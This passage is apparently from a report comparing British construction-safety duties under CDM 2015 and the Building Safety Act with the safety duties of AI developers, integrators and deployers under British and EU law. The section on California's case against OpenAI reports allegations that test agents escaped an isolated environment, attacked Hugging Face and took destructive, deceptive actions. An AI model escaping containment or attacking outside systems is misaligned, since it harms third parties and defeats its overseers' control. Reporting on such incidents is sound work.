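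That last reason is the weakest, because CDM was only one possible cause of the fall in deaths. Hackitt was also not a detached judge of the model, since the law firm Walker Morris noted that it dated from her time at HSE, which is true of the 2015 version. In Construction Management, Cox welcomed Hackitt's review but said that confusion had compromised CDM 2015 in practice. However, Hackitt's case for named roles does not depend on accident figures, because firms had been unclear about who was responsible and naming someone addresses that directly.

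Hackitt wrote that the new roles would be effective only under a "proactive, coherent and powerful system of regulatory oversight", and the existing system was none of these. Construction could start before anyone had approved the plans, and builders could then change the plans completely. People sometimes moved in before the building had a completion certificate. Clients could also hire a private inspector instead of using the council, and those who did were not required to submit full plans. They could get an optional certificate for their plans, but did so in only about 10% of cases.

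### The same titles with a different duty

Parliament responded with the Building Safety Act 2022. *The Building Regulations etc. (Amendment) (England) Regulations 2023* (2023) set out the detailed duties and came into force on 1 October 2023. They cover building work in England generally, from house extensions to tower blocks, except for listed minor jobs. The regulations reuse all five CDM roles and have similar rules on written appointments, householders and clients who fail to appoint anyone. Their aim differs from CDM's in that dutyholders must secure compliance with the building regulations.

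| | CDM 2015 | Building regulations since October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Designer's main duty | Eliminate foreseeable risks so far as is reasonably practicable, and reduce or control the rest | Take all reasonable steps to ensure that a building built to the design would comply |
| Contractor's main duty | Manage the work so that it is without risks, so far as is reasonably practicable | Ensure that the work complies |
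| Deadline for appointing the principal designer | As soon as is practicable, and before construction | Before construction or, for a higher-risk building, before the client applies for approval |
| What the client receives or signs at the end | Receives the health and safety file | Signs a statement that, to the best of its knowledge, the work complies |

CDM 2015 lets a designer weigh cost against risk, but the building regulations set the standard in advance. For example, a building's outer walls must adequately resist the spread of fire. People can argue about what is adequate, but the cost of a better wall does not entitle a designer to knowingly specify an inadequate one.

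The contractor's duty is stricter than the designer's. If an architect takes every reasonable step but still makes a mistake, and the contractor builds exactly what the drawing shows, the architect has complied with the wording of the regulations but the contractor has not. Contractors therefore have a strong reason to question drawings.

Two other provisions address the kind of reliance on others that the inquiry found at Grenfell. A designer who is responsible for only part of a building must consider other design work that directly relates to it and report any concerns about compliance to the principal designer, so an architect could no longer simply assume that the fire engineer had dealt with the panels. The definition of competence also includes "behaviours", such as refusing to do work that would break the building regulations.

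When the work is complete, the principal designer and principal contractor must each sign a statement that they fulfilled their duties. Having to sign may prompt a principal designer to check that someone has assessed the walls. But the statement concerns the principal designer's own conduct and does not certify that the design complies. For most buildings, the client can still legally appoint the principal designer the day before construction starts, so the new rules do little to prevent the late appointments that have been a problem under CDM since 2007.

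### What lawmakers would not leave to the firms

Under CDM 2015, dutyholders manage risks themselves, and nobody outside the project has to approve the design. Lawmakers decided this was not enough for "higher-risk buildings". In England, these are buildings at least 18 metres or seven storeys high that contain at least two homes. Hospitals and care homes of that height also count during design and construction. Hackitt had proposed starting with residential buildings of ten storeys or more.

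The main addition is a series of approval points called gateways. Gateway 1, at the planning stage, covers matters such as access for fire engines. BCIS's *Latest building control approval application data* (2026) calls gateway 2 a "mandatory stop/go point" before construction. The applicant must satisfy the new Building Safety Regulator (BSR) that the design complies. At gateway 3, the BSR decides whether to issue the completion certificate that the finished building needs before residents move in. Builders must also get permission for major changes to the approved design.

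The gateways stop a firm from being the first judge of its own work. Hackitt thought that many firms mainly wanted to build quickly and cheaply, and that the penalties were too small to deter them. Prosecuting a firm after a fire comes too late for the residents, and unsafe cladding is much easier to reject at the design stage than to remove from an occupied tower.

The second addition is the "golden thread", a digital record of the building kept from design through the rest of its life. Davies explains in *Defining the golden thread* that those responsible for an occupied building must keep it accurate, up to date and secure. Unlike the health and safety file under CDM 2015, the golden thread also gives the regulator evidence that the building is still safe.

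Dutyholders must report certain dangers to the regulator as well as to one another. *The Building (Higher-Risk Buildings Procedures) (England) Regulations 2023* require the principal designer and principal contractor to set up a reporting system before construction begins. The official guidance *Reporting a mandatory occurrence* gives the example of a fault in the plans that would be likely to cause a structural failure once the building was in use. The firms must report it even though nobody is in danger yet, and must apply to change the approved plans. Under CDM 2015, a similar warning could stay within the project team.

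Finally, the law makes someone responsible for safety after construction ends. The "principal accountable person", usually the building's owner or manager, must assess and control the risks of fire and structural failure, explain in a safety case how they are doing so, and consult residents. CDM roles end with the project, but a tower can become dangerous through years of poor maintenance. Residents are also less able to protect themselves than construction workers, because they cannot see what is behind a panel, while a steel erector may see a beam twisting and stop work.

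Lawmakers reserved the extra checks for buildings where one failure could kill many people. A new pair of houses has the named dutyholders and ordinary building control, but no national gateway. Anyone applying the roles to AI would also have to decide which systems need extra checks.

### Two principal designers on one project

Many projects now need two principal designers, one under CDM 2015 and one under the building regulations. The law firm Burness Paull's *Building safety principal designers and principal contractors who does what* warns that the responsibilities differ markedly despite the matching titles. For example, a CDM principal designer might consider how workers will lift a cladding panel safely, while the building regulations principal designer has to consider whether the panel will burn.

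Cadman (2024), a chartered surveyor, reported confusion between the two roles and said the industry had been slow to adopt the new one. In February 2026, CIAT's *ICSG working group questionnaire* (2026) said the industry still lacked a consistent understanding of the role. The shared titles, which Hackitt had hoped would prevent confusion, seem to have caused some of it.

A client can use its CDM principal designer as principal designer under the building regulations too, if it certifies this in writing. In Designing Buildings' *ACA President Autumn update*, the president of an architects' association called this a loophole. According to the article, outside consultants with no influence over the design were taking the role and undercutting architects, who need more expensive insurance.

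Architects have an interest in this complaint because they compete for the work, but it has some basis in the regulations. A newly appointed principal designer must have "control over the design work". The provision on certification does not repeat that test, although the person must still be competent and should already have control over the pre-construction phase under CDM 2015. If the client ignored the control test when making the CDM appointment, certifying the same person repeats the mistake under the building regulations.

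### Waiting for approval

The gateways created a backlog of applications. The procedures originally gave the BSR 12 weeks to decide on an application for a new building and eight weeks for work on an existing one, unless the applicant agreed to wait longer. In August 2025 the median time for new buildings was 43 weeks, and the BSR approved only 39% of applications, according to Housing Today (2026).

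Tuahene (2025) reported in *Delays caused by Building Safety Regulator approvals leave leaseholders unsafe, say Lords* that a House of Lords committee heard "consistent and repeated complaints" of decisions taking more than nine months. Some of the applications were to replace dangerous cladding, so a process meant to protect residents kept them in unsafe buildings for longer. The committee also wanted to take smaller works out of the process, according to The Construction Index's *Building Safety Regulator delays unacceptable says Lords committee* (2025).

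A new unit for assessing applications has since cut the delays. The latest gateway 2 figures, from the Building Safety Regulator's *Building control approval application data* (2026), cover the 12 weeks to 1 November 2026:

| Type of work | Decisions | Approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| New buildings and conversions | 42 | 95% | 20 weeks |
| Repairs to unsafe existing buildings, such as replacing cladding | 122 | 93% | 32 weeks |
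| Internal refurbishment | 218 | 91% | 30 weeks |
| NHS healthcare buildings | 21 | 86% | 20 weeks |

The BSR says that clearing old cases has kept the median for repairs high, and that applications from 2026 are taking 22 to 26 weeks. That is still well over the original limit. Most live applications are now for internal refurbishments (1,116 of the 1,687 that BCIS counted), and the regulator received 470 new ones in a period when it decided 218. At that rate, it would need more than a year to clear the existing refurbishment cases even if no more arrived. This supports the Lords committee's proposal on smaller works.

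The rise in approvals does not show that the buildings are safer. Applicants may have learned to prepare better designs, or merely better applications. No new building that passed gateway 2 had reached final assessment at gateway 3 by November 2026. The regulator made 42 gateway 3 decisions on other work, and returned 11 of the applications as invalid for faults such as missing safety documents. It has not yet published enforcement figures, so outsiders cannot tell how often builders depart from approved designs.

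### A separate regulator and a Welsh version

Hackitt had recommended that HSE, councils and fire services work together, without a new regulator. Parliament instead put the BSR inside HSE. On 27 January 2026 the BSR became a separate body under the housing ministry. The government's press release *BSR becomes standalone body in landmark step towards single construction regulator* (2026) presented this as a step towards the single regulator that the Grenfell inquiry had recommended. HSE still enforces CDM 2015 on most sites, so for now the two principal designers on a tower answer to different regulators.

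Wales introduced its own dutyholder and higher-risk rules on 1 July 2026. The dutyholder rules apply to the design and construction of all buildings, and CMS's *Building Safety Act implementation in Wales* describes them as very similar to England's. Higher-risk work needs approval before it starts. But the lawyer Whittaker points out that the Welsh definition of a higher-risk building requires only one home, while England's requires two.

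Wales also chose a different regulator for higher-risk buildings. Local authorities oversee them instead of the BSR (Gibson, 2026, *New building control rules in Wales from July*), which avoids the BSR's queue in England but requires councils to find the necessary specialists. CDM 2015 still covers both countries, so an architect who works in Bristol and Cardiff now follows the same rules for protecting builders in both cities but different rules for protecting residents.

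## The safety duties that AI developers and users already have

AI companies already have some safety duties, although Parliament has not written the CDM roles into a law on AI. In Britain these duties come mainly from the 1974 Act, under which CDM 2015 was made. The European Union has created new duties specifically for AI.

Suppose an AI developer trains a general-purpose model and sells access to it. A software firm, the integrator, builds the model into a product that assigns jobs to warehouse workers and sets the pace at which they lift boxes. A warehouse business, the deployer, buys the product and uses it in its own work. If the product schedules too many heavy lifts in a row, workers will hurt their backs.

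### What British law asks of suppliers

Section 2 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* requires the warehouse business, as the workers' employer, to provide safe systems of work so far as is reasonably practicable. A lifting schedule is part of a system of work whether a supervisor or a computer draws it up.

Section 6 of the Act applies further up the supply chain. Anyone who designs, manufactures, imports or supplies an "article for use at work" must ensure, so far as is reasonably practicable, that it will be safe when people at work set, use, clean or maintain it. They must also:

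- carry out or arrange whatever testing this requires
- give the people they supply adequate information about the use for which they designed or tested the article, and about the conditions for using it safely
- send those people revised information, so far as is reasonably practicable, if a serious risk comes to light later.

Designers and manufacturers must also do any research needed to discover risks, and must eliminate or minimise them so far as is reasonably practicable.

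The duty to send revised information goes further than CDM 2015, which does not require a designer to warn the owner of a finished building. Suppose section 6 covers the model, and in 2028 its developer discovers that the model tends to ignore weight limits when it plans long shifts. The developer would have to warn the integrator, and the integrator would have to warn the warehouse business, because each supplier owes the duty to its own customers.

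A supplier cannot simply blame misuse, because the law disregards a danger only if nobody could reasonably have foreseen the circumstances in which it would arise. The original 1974 wording required an article to be safe only "when properly used", but Parliament later removed that phrase. An integrator could easily foresee that a manager might set an unrealistic target for boxes per hour. A clear warning about the target would still help the integrator, because a court must take account of any relevant information or advice the supplier gave.

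Section 6 limits each company's duty to matters within its control. A company can also rely on someone else's tests where that is reasonable, so the integrator would not have to repeat all of the developer's work. But the developer probably never tested the model on lifting schedules, and the integrator could hardly rely on tests of other tasks.

#### When the customer promises to take precautions

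A customer can take over part of a supplier's duty by promising in writing to take specified steps that will make the article safe, so far as is reasonably practicable. The warehouse business might promise that a trained supervisor will check every schedule before workers see it. This would relieve the integrator of its duty to make the product safe, but only as far as is reasonable given the terms of the promise. The integrator would still have a duty to do research and to inform its customer.

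A standard term that makes customers "responsible for safe use" would probably not be enough, because it specifies no steps. Even a detailed promise helps only if the customer can keep it, and a supervisor with 300 schedules to approve before the morning shift will not study each one.

Importers cannot use the customer's promise, or the limit to matters within their own control, to escape responsibility for what a foreign designer or manufacturer did. CDM 2015 has a similar rule for designs from abroad. The rule for importers clearly covers a British firm that imports a robot containing an American model. It is less clear whether a firm "imports" anything when it sends requests over the internet to a model on an American server.

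#### Whether software is an "article"

In 2018 a member of the House of Lords asked whether section 6 of the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 applied to AI software that controls physical things at work, designs articles for use there, or supports decisions affecting people's health and safety. The government replied that section 6 "applies to artificial intelligence and machine learning software" (answer HL8200, as reproduced by Parallel Parliament), without distinguishing between the three kinds. It added that the Act prescribes no particular tests, so suppliers must develop tests good enough to show their product is safe.

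A minister's answer does not bind a court, and the Act's wording leaves room for doubt. Pinsent Masons' *Product regulations protecting workers*, a law firm's guide from 2018, explains that an article for use at work means plant designed for people to use at work, or a component of such plant. Plant means any machinery, equipment or appliance. Software that steers a forklift truck fits this definition quite well as a component. The scheduling product is harder to classify because it runs on a remote server and workers see only a list on a screen. A prosecutor could call it equipment. The defence could reply that Parliament had physical objects in mind in 1974 and that courts should not stretch a criminal offence, just as the Court of Appeal declined to stretch the word "prepares" in the Paul Wurth case.

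Home use alone would not exempt the developer of a general-purpose model. *Health and Safety at Work Act* quotes the definition of an article for use at work, which covers plant designed for use at work "whether exclusively or not". The developer could better argue that it sells a service and does not supply an article.

The government has shown little interest in applying its 2018 answer. The Department for Work and Pensions, which gave that answer, was later asked what testing had taken place under section 6 on AI software supplied to it. According to Parallel Parliament, the department replied that it was exploring AI in a "safe, transparent, ethical and considered way" and would work with HSE where appropriate, but it did not describe any tests.

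#### HSE's plans

HSE set out its current position in a statement covering its plans for 2026/27. HSE regulates AI that affects safety in the workplaces it is responsible for, and it oversees the safety of machinery and other products supplied for use at work. It considers that the 1974 Act's goal-setting duties apply to AI as to any other technology. Anyone whose use of AI affects health and safety at work must assess the risks, including cyber security threats, and reduce them so far as is reasonably practicable.

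The statement does not mention section 6 or explain what the developer of a general-purpose model should test. HSE plans to publish new guidance on how health and safety law applies to AI. The version of the statement on its website at the end of 2025 did not include this plan. HSE is also contributing to a government review of product safety law that includes AI, and studying how people's performance changes when they rely on a machine to think for them. That research concerns major hazards and critical infrastructure, but it is also relevant to any precaution that relies on a supervisor to catch a computer's mistakes.

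For now, a developer has little official guidance on what is reasonably practicable. An architect can look up HSE's advice on edge protection, but there is no comparable body of good practice for a language model that plans physical work.

### The EU's division of duties

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act (the AI Act) regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose and general-purpose models according to their capabilities (European Parliament Research, *AI Act*, 2025). Its main safety duties concern "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists examples such as safety components in transport networks, software that scores exams, and tools for recruiting and managing workers. The warehouse product would be high-risk if it assigned jobs based on each worker's behaviour, such as how fast they worked the week before.

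Most of the duties fall on the "provider", the company that develops a system, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the market under its own name. For the warehouse product this is the integrator. Under Article 9 it must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those that arise from foreseeable misuse. It must then deal with them in this order:

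1. Eliminate or reduce the risks through design, as far as is technically feasible.
2. Mitigate and control those it cannot eliminate.
3. Give deployers the information they need and, where appropriate, training.

This is close to the order a designer follows under CDM 2015. The integrator might write a fixed limit on heavy lifts per hour into ordinary software that the model cannot override, and only then consider what to tell supervisors. "Technically feasible" does not mention cost, so it looks stricter than "reasonably practicable". However, cost could still affect the decision in two ways, because Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably deal with through design or information, and it allows a residual risk that the provider judges acceptable.

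The provider's instructions must tell deployers what the system is for, how accurate it is, which foreseeable circumstances could make it dangerous and how people should oversee it. Deployers must follow these instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. They must also monitor the system, keep its automatic records for at least six months, and tell workers before using the system on them. If a deployer has reason to think the system is dangerous even when used as instructed, it must stop using the system and inform the provider and the authorities.

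#### Becoming a provider by changing a system

Under Article 25, a company further down the chain takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or puts a system that was not high-risk to a high-risk use. *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (Mills, 2026), a trade news article, includes this rule among the main points for deployers. If the warehouse business used an ordinary office chatbot to assign jobs according to each worker's speed, it would become the provider of a high-risk system. CDM 2015 similarly treats a contractor who alters a specification as the designer of the alteration.

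The original provider is then no longer responsible for that system, but it must cooperate with the new provider and give it the necessary information and technical access. The original provider can avoid these duties by clearly specifying that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A chatbot company therefore has a good reason to forbid high-risk uses in its terms, whether or not it expects customers to obey.

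#### What the developer of the model owes

Article 53 requires the developer of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation and to give integrators enough information to understand the model's capabilities and limitations and to meet their own obligations. The information must cover at least the tasks the model is meant to perform, the uses its developer permits, its technical requirements and the data used to build it. Developers that publish a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from these duties, unless the model poses "systemic risk".

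Systemic risk is the risk of large-scale harm, for example to public health or security, that can spread through the supply chain. The AI Act presumes that a model can cause such harm if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer of such a model must test it, assess and mitigate its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft.

A few dozen back injuries in warehouses would not be a systemic risk. If the model is unreliable at arithmetic, the developer must tell the integrator, but Article 53 of the EU AI Act does not require the developer to improve the model's arithmetic. The integrator has the duty to reduce the risk of injury by design, and it may be able to work around the fault but usually cannot retrain the model.

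#### What applies in December 2026

Lawmakers postponed much of this in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*. One reason was that the bodies writing the technical standards for high-risk systems had missed two deadlines. European Parliament Research reports that only one of these standards, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026. The law firm Steptoe notes in *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* that the amendments did not defer the duties on general-purpose models.

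| Part of the AI Act | Start date | In force on 5 December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| The original bans, such as social scoring | 2 February 2025 | Yes |
| Duties of general-purpose model developers | 2 August 2025, with fines possible from 2 August 2026 | Yes |
| Most transparency rules, such as telling people that they are dealing with an AI | 2 August 2026 | Yes |
| Ban on AI that produces non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 | Yes |
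| Duties for listed high-risk uses, such as managing workers | 2 December 2027 | No |
| Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 | No |

The integrator of the warehouse product therefore has another year before the AI Act requires it to reduce risks through design, as does the deployer before it must follow the instructions. The developer must already supply its information.

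Different rules will apply to AI inside machines. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that lawmakers feared an overlap with the EU's machinery regulation, so they moved machines to the part of the AI Act that leaves the details to sector-specific law. If the same model steered a forklift truck and assigned jobs, two sets of rules could apply in one warehouse.

### Compensation for defective software

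The EU's new Product Liability Directive gives injured workers a route to compensation, which the AI Act does not. Member states must write the Directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products that reach the market or enter service after that date, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. The Council of the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) counts software as a product even if customers only use it over the internet, which avoids the argument about "articles" under the 1974 Act. DataGuidance's *EU* adds that anyone who develops AI systems counts as a manufacturer.

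The injured person has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless. Courts can presume the defect or the causal link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. Under the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, a product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. In deciding this, courts must consider the reasonably foreseeable effect of other products that people will use with it.

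If a defective component makes the finished product defective, the makers of both are liable. A worker with a back injury could therefore claim the full amount from the integrator or, if the model was defective, from the AI developer. The developer would have a defence if the fault lay in the integrator's design or in the integrator's instructions to the developer. A dispute over the warehouse product would probably depend on whether the model performed its task badly or the integrator had chosen the wrong task for it.

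Manufacturers can normally avoid liability for a defect that arose after the product went on sale. The *EU Product Liability Directive 101 chart* shows that they lose this defence if the defect was caused by an update, a missing update or a substantial modification within their control. An AI developer can keep changing its product after sale, unlike an architect, who has no continuing control over a roof. If the developer replaces the model behind the warehouse product with a cheaper version that miscounts lifts, it cannot defend itself by arguing that the product was safe when the customer bought it.

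The Directive also lets manufacturers argue that nobody could have discovered the defect given the state of scientific and technical knowledge, though member states may restrict this defence. A developer could not use it for a defect that it missed only because it did not look.

Under the Directive, a company that sells an AI agent under its own brand is liable for harm to people but not for money the agent loses, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026). The Directive does not apply in Great Britain. Farrer & Co's *Liability for AI in the supply chain* advises businesses that it will be difficult to hold the supplier of a generic AI system liable under English law, because the supplier is unlikely to know what the customer will use the system for and its standard terms will usually limit its liability. The more the supplier adapts the system to a customer's stated purpose, the more likely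 it is to be liable.

The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive to make it easier to sue for negligence, but later withdrew it. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that members of the European Parliament are split over whether to revive such rules. One gap is harm during testing. According to Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, recent incidents with AI agents have intensified the debate over who should be held responsible for it.

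### California's case against OpenAI

A lawsuit in California concerns that kind of harm. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of an environment meant to be isolated and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. He wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

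The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI knew its models could take destructive and deceptive actions to complete a task, removed safeguards while training and testing them, and ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. OpenAI had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. The complaint says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. These incidents would be strong evidence of foreseeability if most of them happened before July, but the complaint's introduction does not give their dates.

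OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified, and that it has strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports since the attack. This reply is weak on foreseeability, because OpenAI could foresee a problem that every lab has identified, but it may help the company argue that nobody yet knows how to prevent such incidents. In the Luton Airport case, the Court of Appeal was wary of a similar argument that the crossing was typical. A Californian court will apply different law, because Bonta's claims rest on unfair competition and public nuisance.

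The agents ran on experimental models that OpenAI still controlled. No integrator had built them into a product and no deployer had chosen how to use them, so the court does not have to divide responsibility among companies in a supply chain. A ruling against OpenAI would therefore give little guidance on what a developer must foresee once another company has adapted its model.

European and British law would be hard to apply to these facts. The AI Act generally excludes testing and development before a system or model reaches the market, though its duty to mitigate systemic risk refers to risks from a model's development. The Product Liability Directive applies only to products on the market or in service. Section 3 of the 1974 Act could cover a developer's own tests, but only if they put someone's health or safety at risk, which data theft usually does not.

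### Coordination and competence

Existing law contains far fewer rules on how these companies should work together. When the AI Act's high-risk duties begin, an integrator and its suppliers will have to agree in writing on the information and technical access the integrator needs. This is useful, but it doesn't make anyone responsible for checking that the model, the product and the warehouse's working methods are safe together.

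The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models deals with coordination inside a single company. Under the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a developer must decide who oversees systemic risk, who owns it, who supports and monitors its management, and who provides assurance that the arrangements work. It must also give these people enough money, staff, information and computing power. This structure does not include the integrator or the deployer.

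The table lists each company's safety duties. It omits the Product Liability Directive, which determines who pays for harm but does not directly require precautions. "None" means that these laws contain no express duty of that kind.

| Who has the duty | Reduce risk by design | Pass on information | Coordinate with other firms | Check other firms' competence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designer or supplier, Great Britain (section 6, if software is an "article") | Yes, so far as is reasonably practicable | Yes, to customers, including serious risks found later | **None** | **None** |
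| Employer that uses AI, Great Britain | Yes, in its own systems of work | Yes, to its workers | Only with employers who share the workplace | **None** |
| Developer of a general-purpose model, EU | Only systemic risks, and only for the most capable models | Yes, to integrators | **None** (the voluntary code covers roles inside the company) | **None** |
| Provider of a high-risk system, usually the integrator, EU, from December 2027 at the earliest | Yes, as far as is technically feasible | Yes, to deployers | Only a written agreement with suppliers | **None** |
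| Deployer of a high-risk system, EU, from December 2027 at the earliest | **None** | Yes, to workers, and to the provider if it finds a danger | **None** | **None** (it must choose competent people for its own oversight) |

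## Whether safety duties should fall on the AI developer, the deployer or both

If the warehouse product injures workers by scheduling too many heavy lifts, at least three companies could have prevented it. The AI developer could have trained a model that follows weight limits more reliably. The integrator could have written a fixed limit into its software, and the warehouse business could have set a slower pace. Existing law gives each of them some duties, but lawmakers still have to decide who should hold any new ones.

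Writers on this question call the developer "upstream" and the companies that build on its model or use it "downstream". One company can be both. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) gives the example of OpenAI, which researches models, sells them to other firms and runs its own chatbot.

### The case for each end of the chain

The developer knows how it trained the model and can change it. If the developer corrects a fault, the correction reaches every product built on the model. Otherwise, each integrator would have to find the fault and work around it. Mozilla's paper *The AI Act and Foundation Models Considerations for Trilogue* argued that original developers are best placed to deal with some risks and the only ones who can deal with others.

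*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) gives some practical reasons for placing duties on upstream developers. They generally have plenty of money and staff. The companies that modify their models are numerous and varied, and regulation can weigh more heavily on the small ones. A company that modifies a model may also be unable to find the risks it has created if it knows too little about the original.

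However, the developer does not know how heavy the boxes are, how long the shifts last or whether a supervisor has time to check the schedules. Williams and colleagues think developers probably cannot predict the risks of every modification. The warehouse business can slow the work down or stop using the product within hours.

Downstream companies can also undo a developer's precautions. A developer might train its model to refuse requests for help with chemical weapons, and another company might remove those refusals with further training. A duty on the developer alone would not cover the other company's actions, or might lead the developer to forbid useful changes to protect itself.

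Williams and colleagues conclude that regulation should require developers to reduce the risks from later modifications, for example through built-in safeguards and limits on what others can change. They say governments should add targeted duties for downstream companies if those companies could still raise the risk to an unacceptable level. Their article is mainly about severe dangers such as cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and does not cover companies that use a model without modifying it. Back injuries depend much more on the workplace than these dangers do, so the case for downstream duties is stronger for the warehouse product than for a model that could help someone make a weapon.

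### How a rule for one company can lower safety

In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) used game theory and found that a weak rule covering only the downstream company can make the final product less safe than no rule at all.

Their model has a regulator, a developer and a "specialist", which adapts the developer's technology for a particular field, as the integrator does in the warehouse example. They act in this order:

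1. The regulator announces a minimum level of safety for the developer, the specialist or both.
2. The two companies agree how to share the revenue.
3. The developer raises safety from zero to b₀.
4. The specialist raises it further, to b₁.
5. The companies share the revenue from the finished product.

If either company withdraws, both earn nothing. Each further unit of safety costs more than the last. In the simplest version, revenue is proportional to the final level of safety.

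#### A worked case

Suppose the companies always share revenue equally and the product earns 2 for each unit of safety. Making the technology safer costs the developer 0.5b₀² and the specialist 0.5(b₁ − b₀)². Their profits are then:

developer's profit = b₁ − 0.5b₀²

specialist's profit = b₁ − 0.5(b₁ − b₀)²

The specialist moves last. It improves safety until a little more would cost as much as it brings in, which happens when it has added 1 to the developer's safety level, b₀. The developer can predict this, so it expects a profit of b₀ + 1 − 0.5b₀², which is highest when b₀ is 1. Without any rules, final safety is therefore 2 and each company earns 1.5.

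Now suppose the regulator requires the specialist's product to reach a safety level of at least 1.6. Final safety falls from 2 to 1.6, because the developer stops investing. If the developer invests nothing, the specialist has to reach 1.6 alone, which costs it 1.28 and leaves a profit of 0.32. That is still better for the specialist than withdrawing, so the developer can earn 1.6 without spending anything, more than the 1.5 it earned before.

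Before the rule, a developer that invested nothing would have earned only 1, because the specialist would have stopped there. The rule guarantees that the specialist makes up most of the shortfall. If the regulator also requires the developer to reach at least 1, the specialist again adds 1 and final safety returns to 2.

The table applies the same formulas to some other rules.

| Minimum safety required | b₀ | b₁ (final safety) | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
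|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Specialist 1.6 | 0 | 1.6 | 1.60 | 0.32 |
| Developer 1, specialist 1.6 | 1 | 2 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Specialist 3 | 0.55 | 3 | 2.85 | 0 |
| Developer 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 1.38 | 2.00 |
| Developer 2, specialist 4 | 2 | 4 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

A strict rule for the specialist alone raises safety, but the developer contributes only enough to keep the specialist from withdrawing. A rule for the developer alone also raises safety in this case, at the developer's expense.

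Under the last rule, safety doubles and both companies earn more than they would without regulation. They could not achieve this by simply trusting each other. Once the developer had invested 2, the specialist would earn 2.5 by stopping at 3 but only 2 by going on to 4. The developer would expect this and invest less. Laufer and colleagues call regulation a "commitment device" because it makes each company keep its side of such a bargain, and they suggest this may be one reason companies sometimes ask for regulation.

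#### When the companies can bargain

Assuming fixed shares overstates the problem, because in the paper the companies negotiate their shares after they learn the rules. With a minimum of 1.6 for the specialist, they could agree to give the developer just under 40% of the revenue. The developer would then earn slightly more by contributing than by investing nothing, and final safety would stay at 2. The companies would have good reason to agree to this, since their combined profit would be about 2.96, compared with 1.92 under equal shares.

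Bargaining does not always solve the problem. In the paper's example, which uses smaller numbers, safety is 0.50 without regulation and falls to 0.49 when the specialist must reach 0.49. The developer negotiates a share of about 88% of the revenue. The example shows that a rule can backfire, but because safety drops by only 2%, it gives little evidence that the rule would do much damage.

Laufer and colleagues proved that, for any fixed split that gives both companies something, there is a minimum that reduces safety if imposed on the specialist alone. That minimum is always below the level the companies would have reached without a rule. The proof assumes that costs and revenue take the same form as in the worked case. They also proved that raising both companies' obligations slightly above what they would have chosen makes both better off.

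They then calculated 49,686 games in which the companies could invest in performance as well as safety. Some rules backfired under each of the three bargaining methods they tried, usually when the minimum was just below the unregulated level and fell mainly on the specialist. The rules that benefited both companies made roughly equal demands on them. The games varied the rules and the revenue shares but kept the same simple costs, so even this many games give little indication of how common the effect would be across real industries.

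#### How realistic the assumptions are

The model measures safety on a single scale and treats a unit from the specialist as equal to a unit from the developer. In practice, a limit on lifts per hour cannot replace an AI model that counts properly, because the software may depend on that count. The single-scale model also excludes the possibility that the specialist makes the technology less safe, although Williams and colleagues describe companies doing that. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider* (2026) argues that the parts of an AI supply chain can reinforce or counteract one another, which a single number cannot represent.

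It also assumes that nobody breaks the rules. In the worked case, a developer that invests nothing earns 1.6 if the specialist complies but only 1 if the specialist ignores the rule. It would invest nothing only if it thought the chance of compliance was better than five in six. British courts have rarely convicted anyone under the construction designer's duty, so a developer might reasonably doubt that compliance is that likely. Weak enforcement would then prevent the rule from backfiring, but only because the rule would have little effect.

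The most important assumption is that buyers pay for safety, but the workers who hurt their backs do not buy the scheduling product. If the warehouse business mainly wants speed, the developer and the integrator may put very little into safety without regulation, and any minimum above that low level would be an improvement. A minimum is therefore least likely to backfire where people outside the market most need protection. The paper also counts only profits when it describes both companies as better off, so it leaves out the workers.

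Finally, the model has no deployer and only one source of income. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) points out that developers also sell the computing power that other companies use for fine-tuning (training an AI model further for a particular job). A developer that earns money from fine-tuning has even more reason to leave it to the specialist.

The size of the effect is therefore uncertain, but the reasoning is sound. A developer has less reason to fix a fault if the law guarantees that someone else will. This is a good argument for giving the developer its own duties whenever lawmakers regulate downstream companies.

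### What the companies can see of one another

A duty is of little use if the company that has it cannot get the information it needs to fulfil it. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023) argue in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* that companies in an AI supply chain depend on one another without necessarily knowing that the others exist. A company may understand little about firms even one or two steps away, a limit they call the "accountability horizon".

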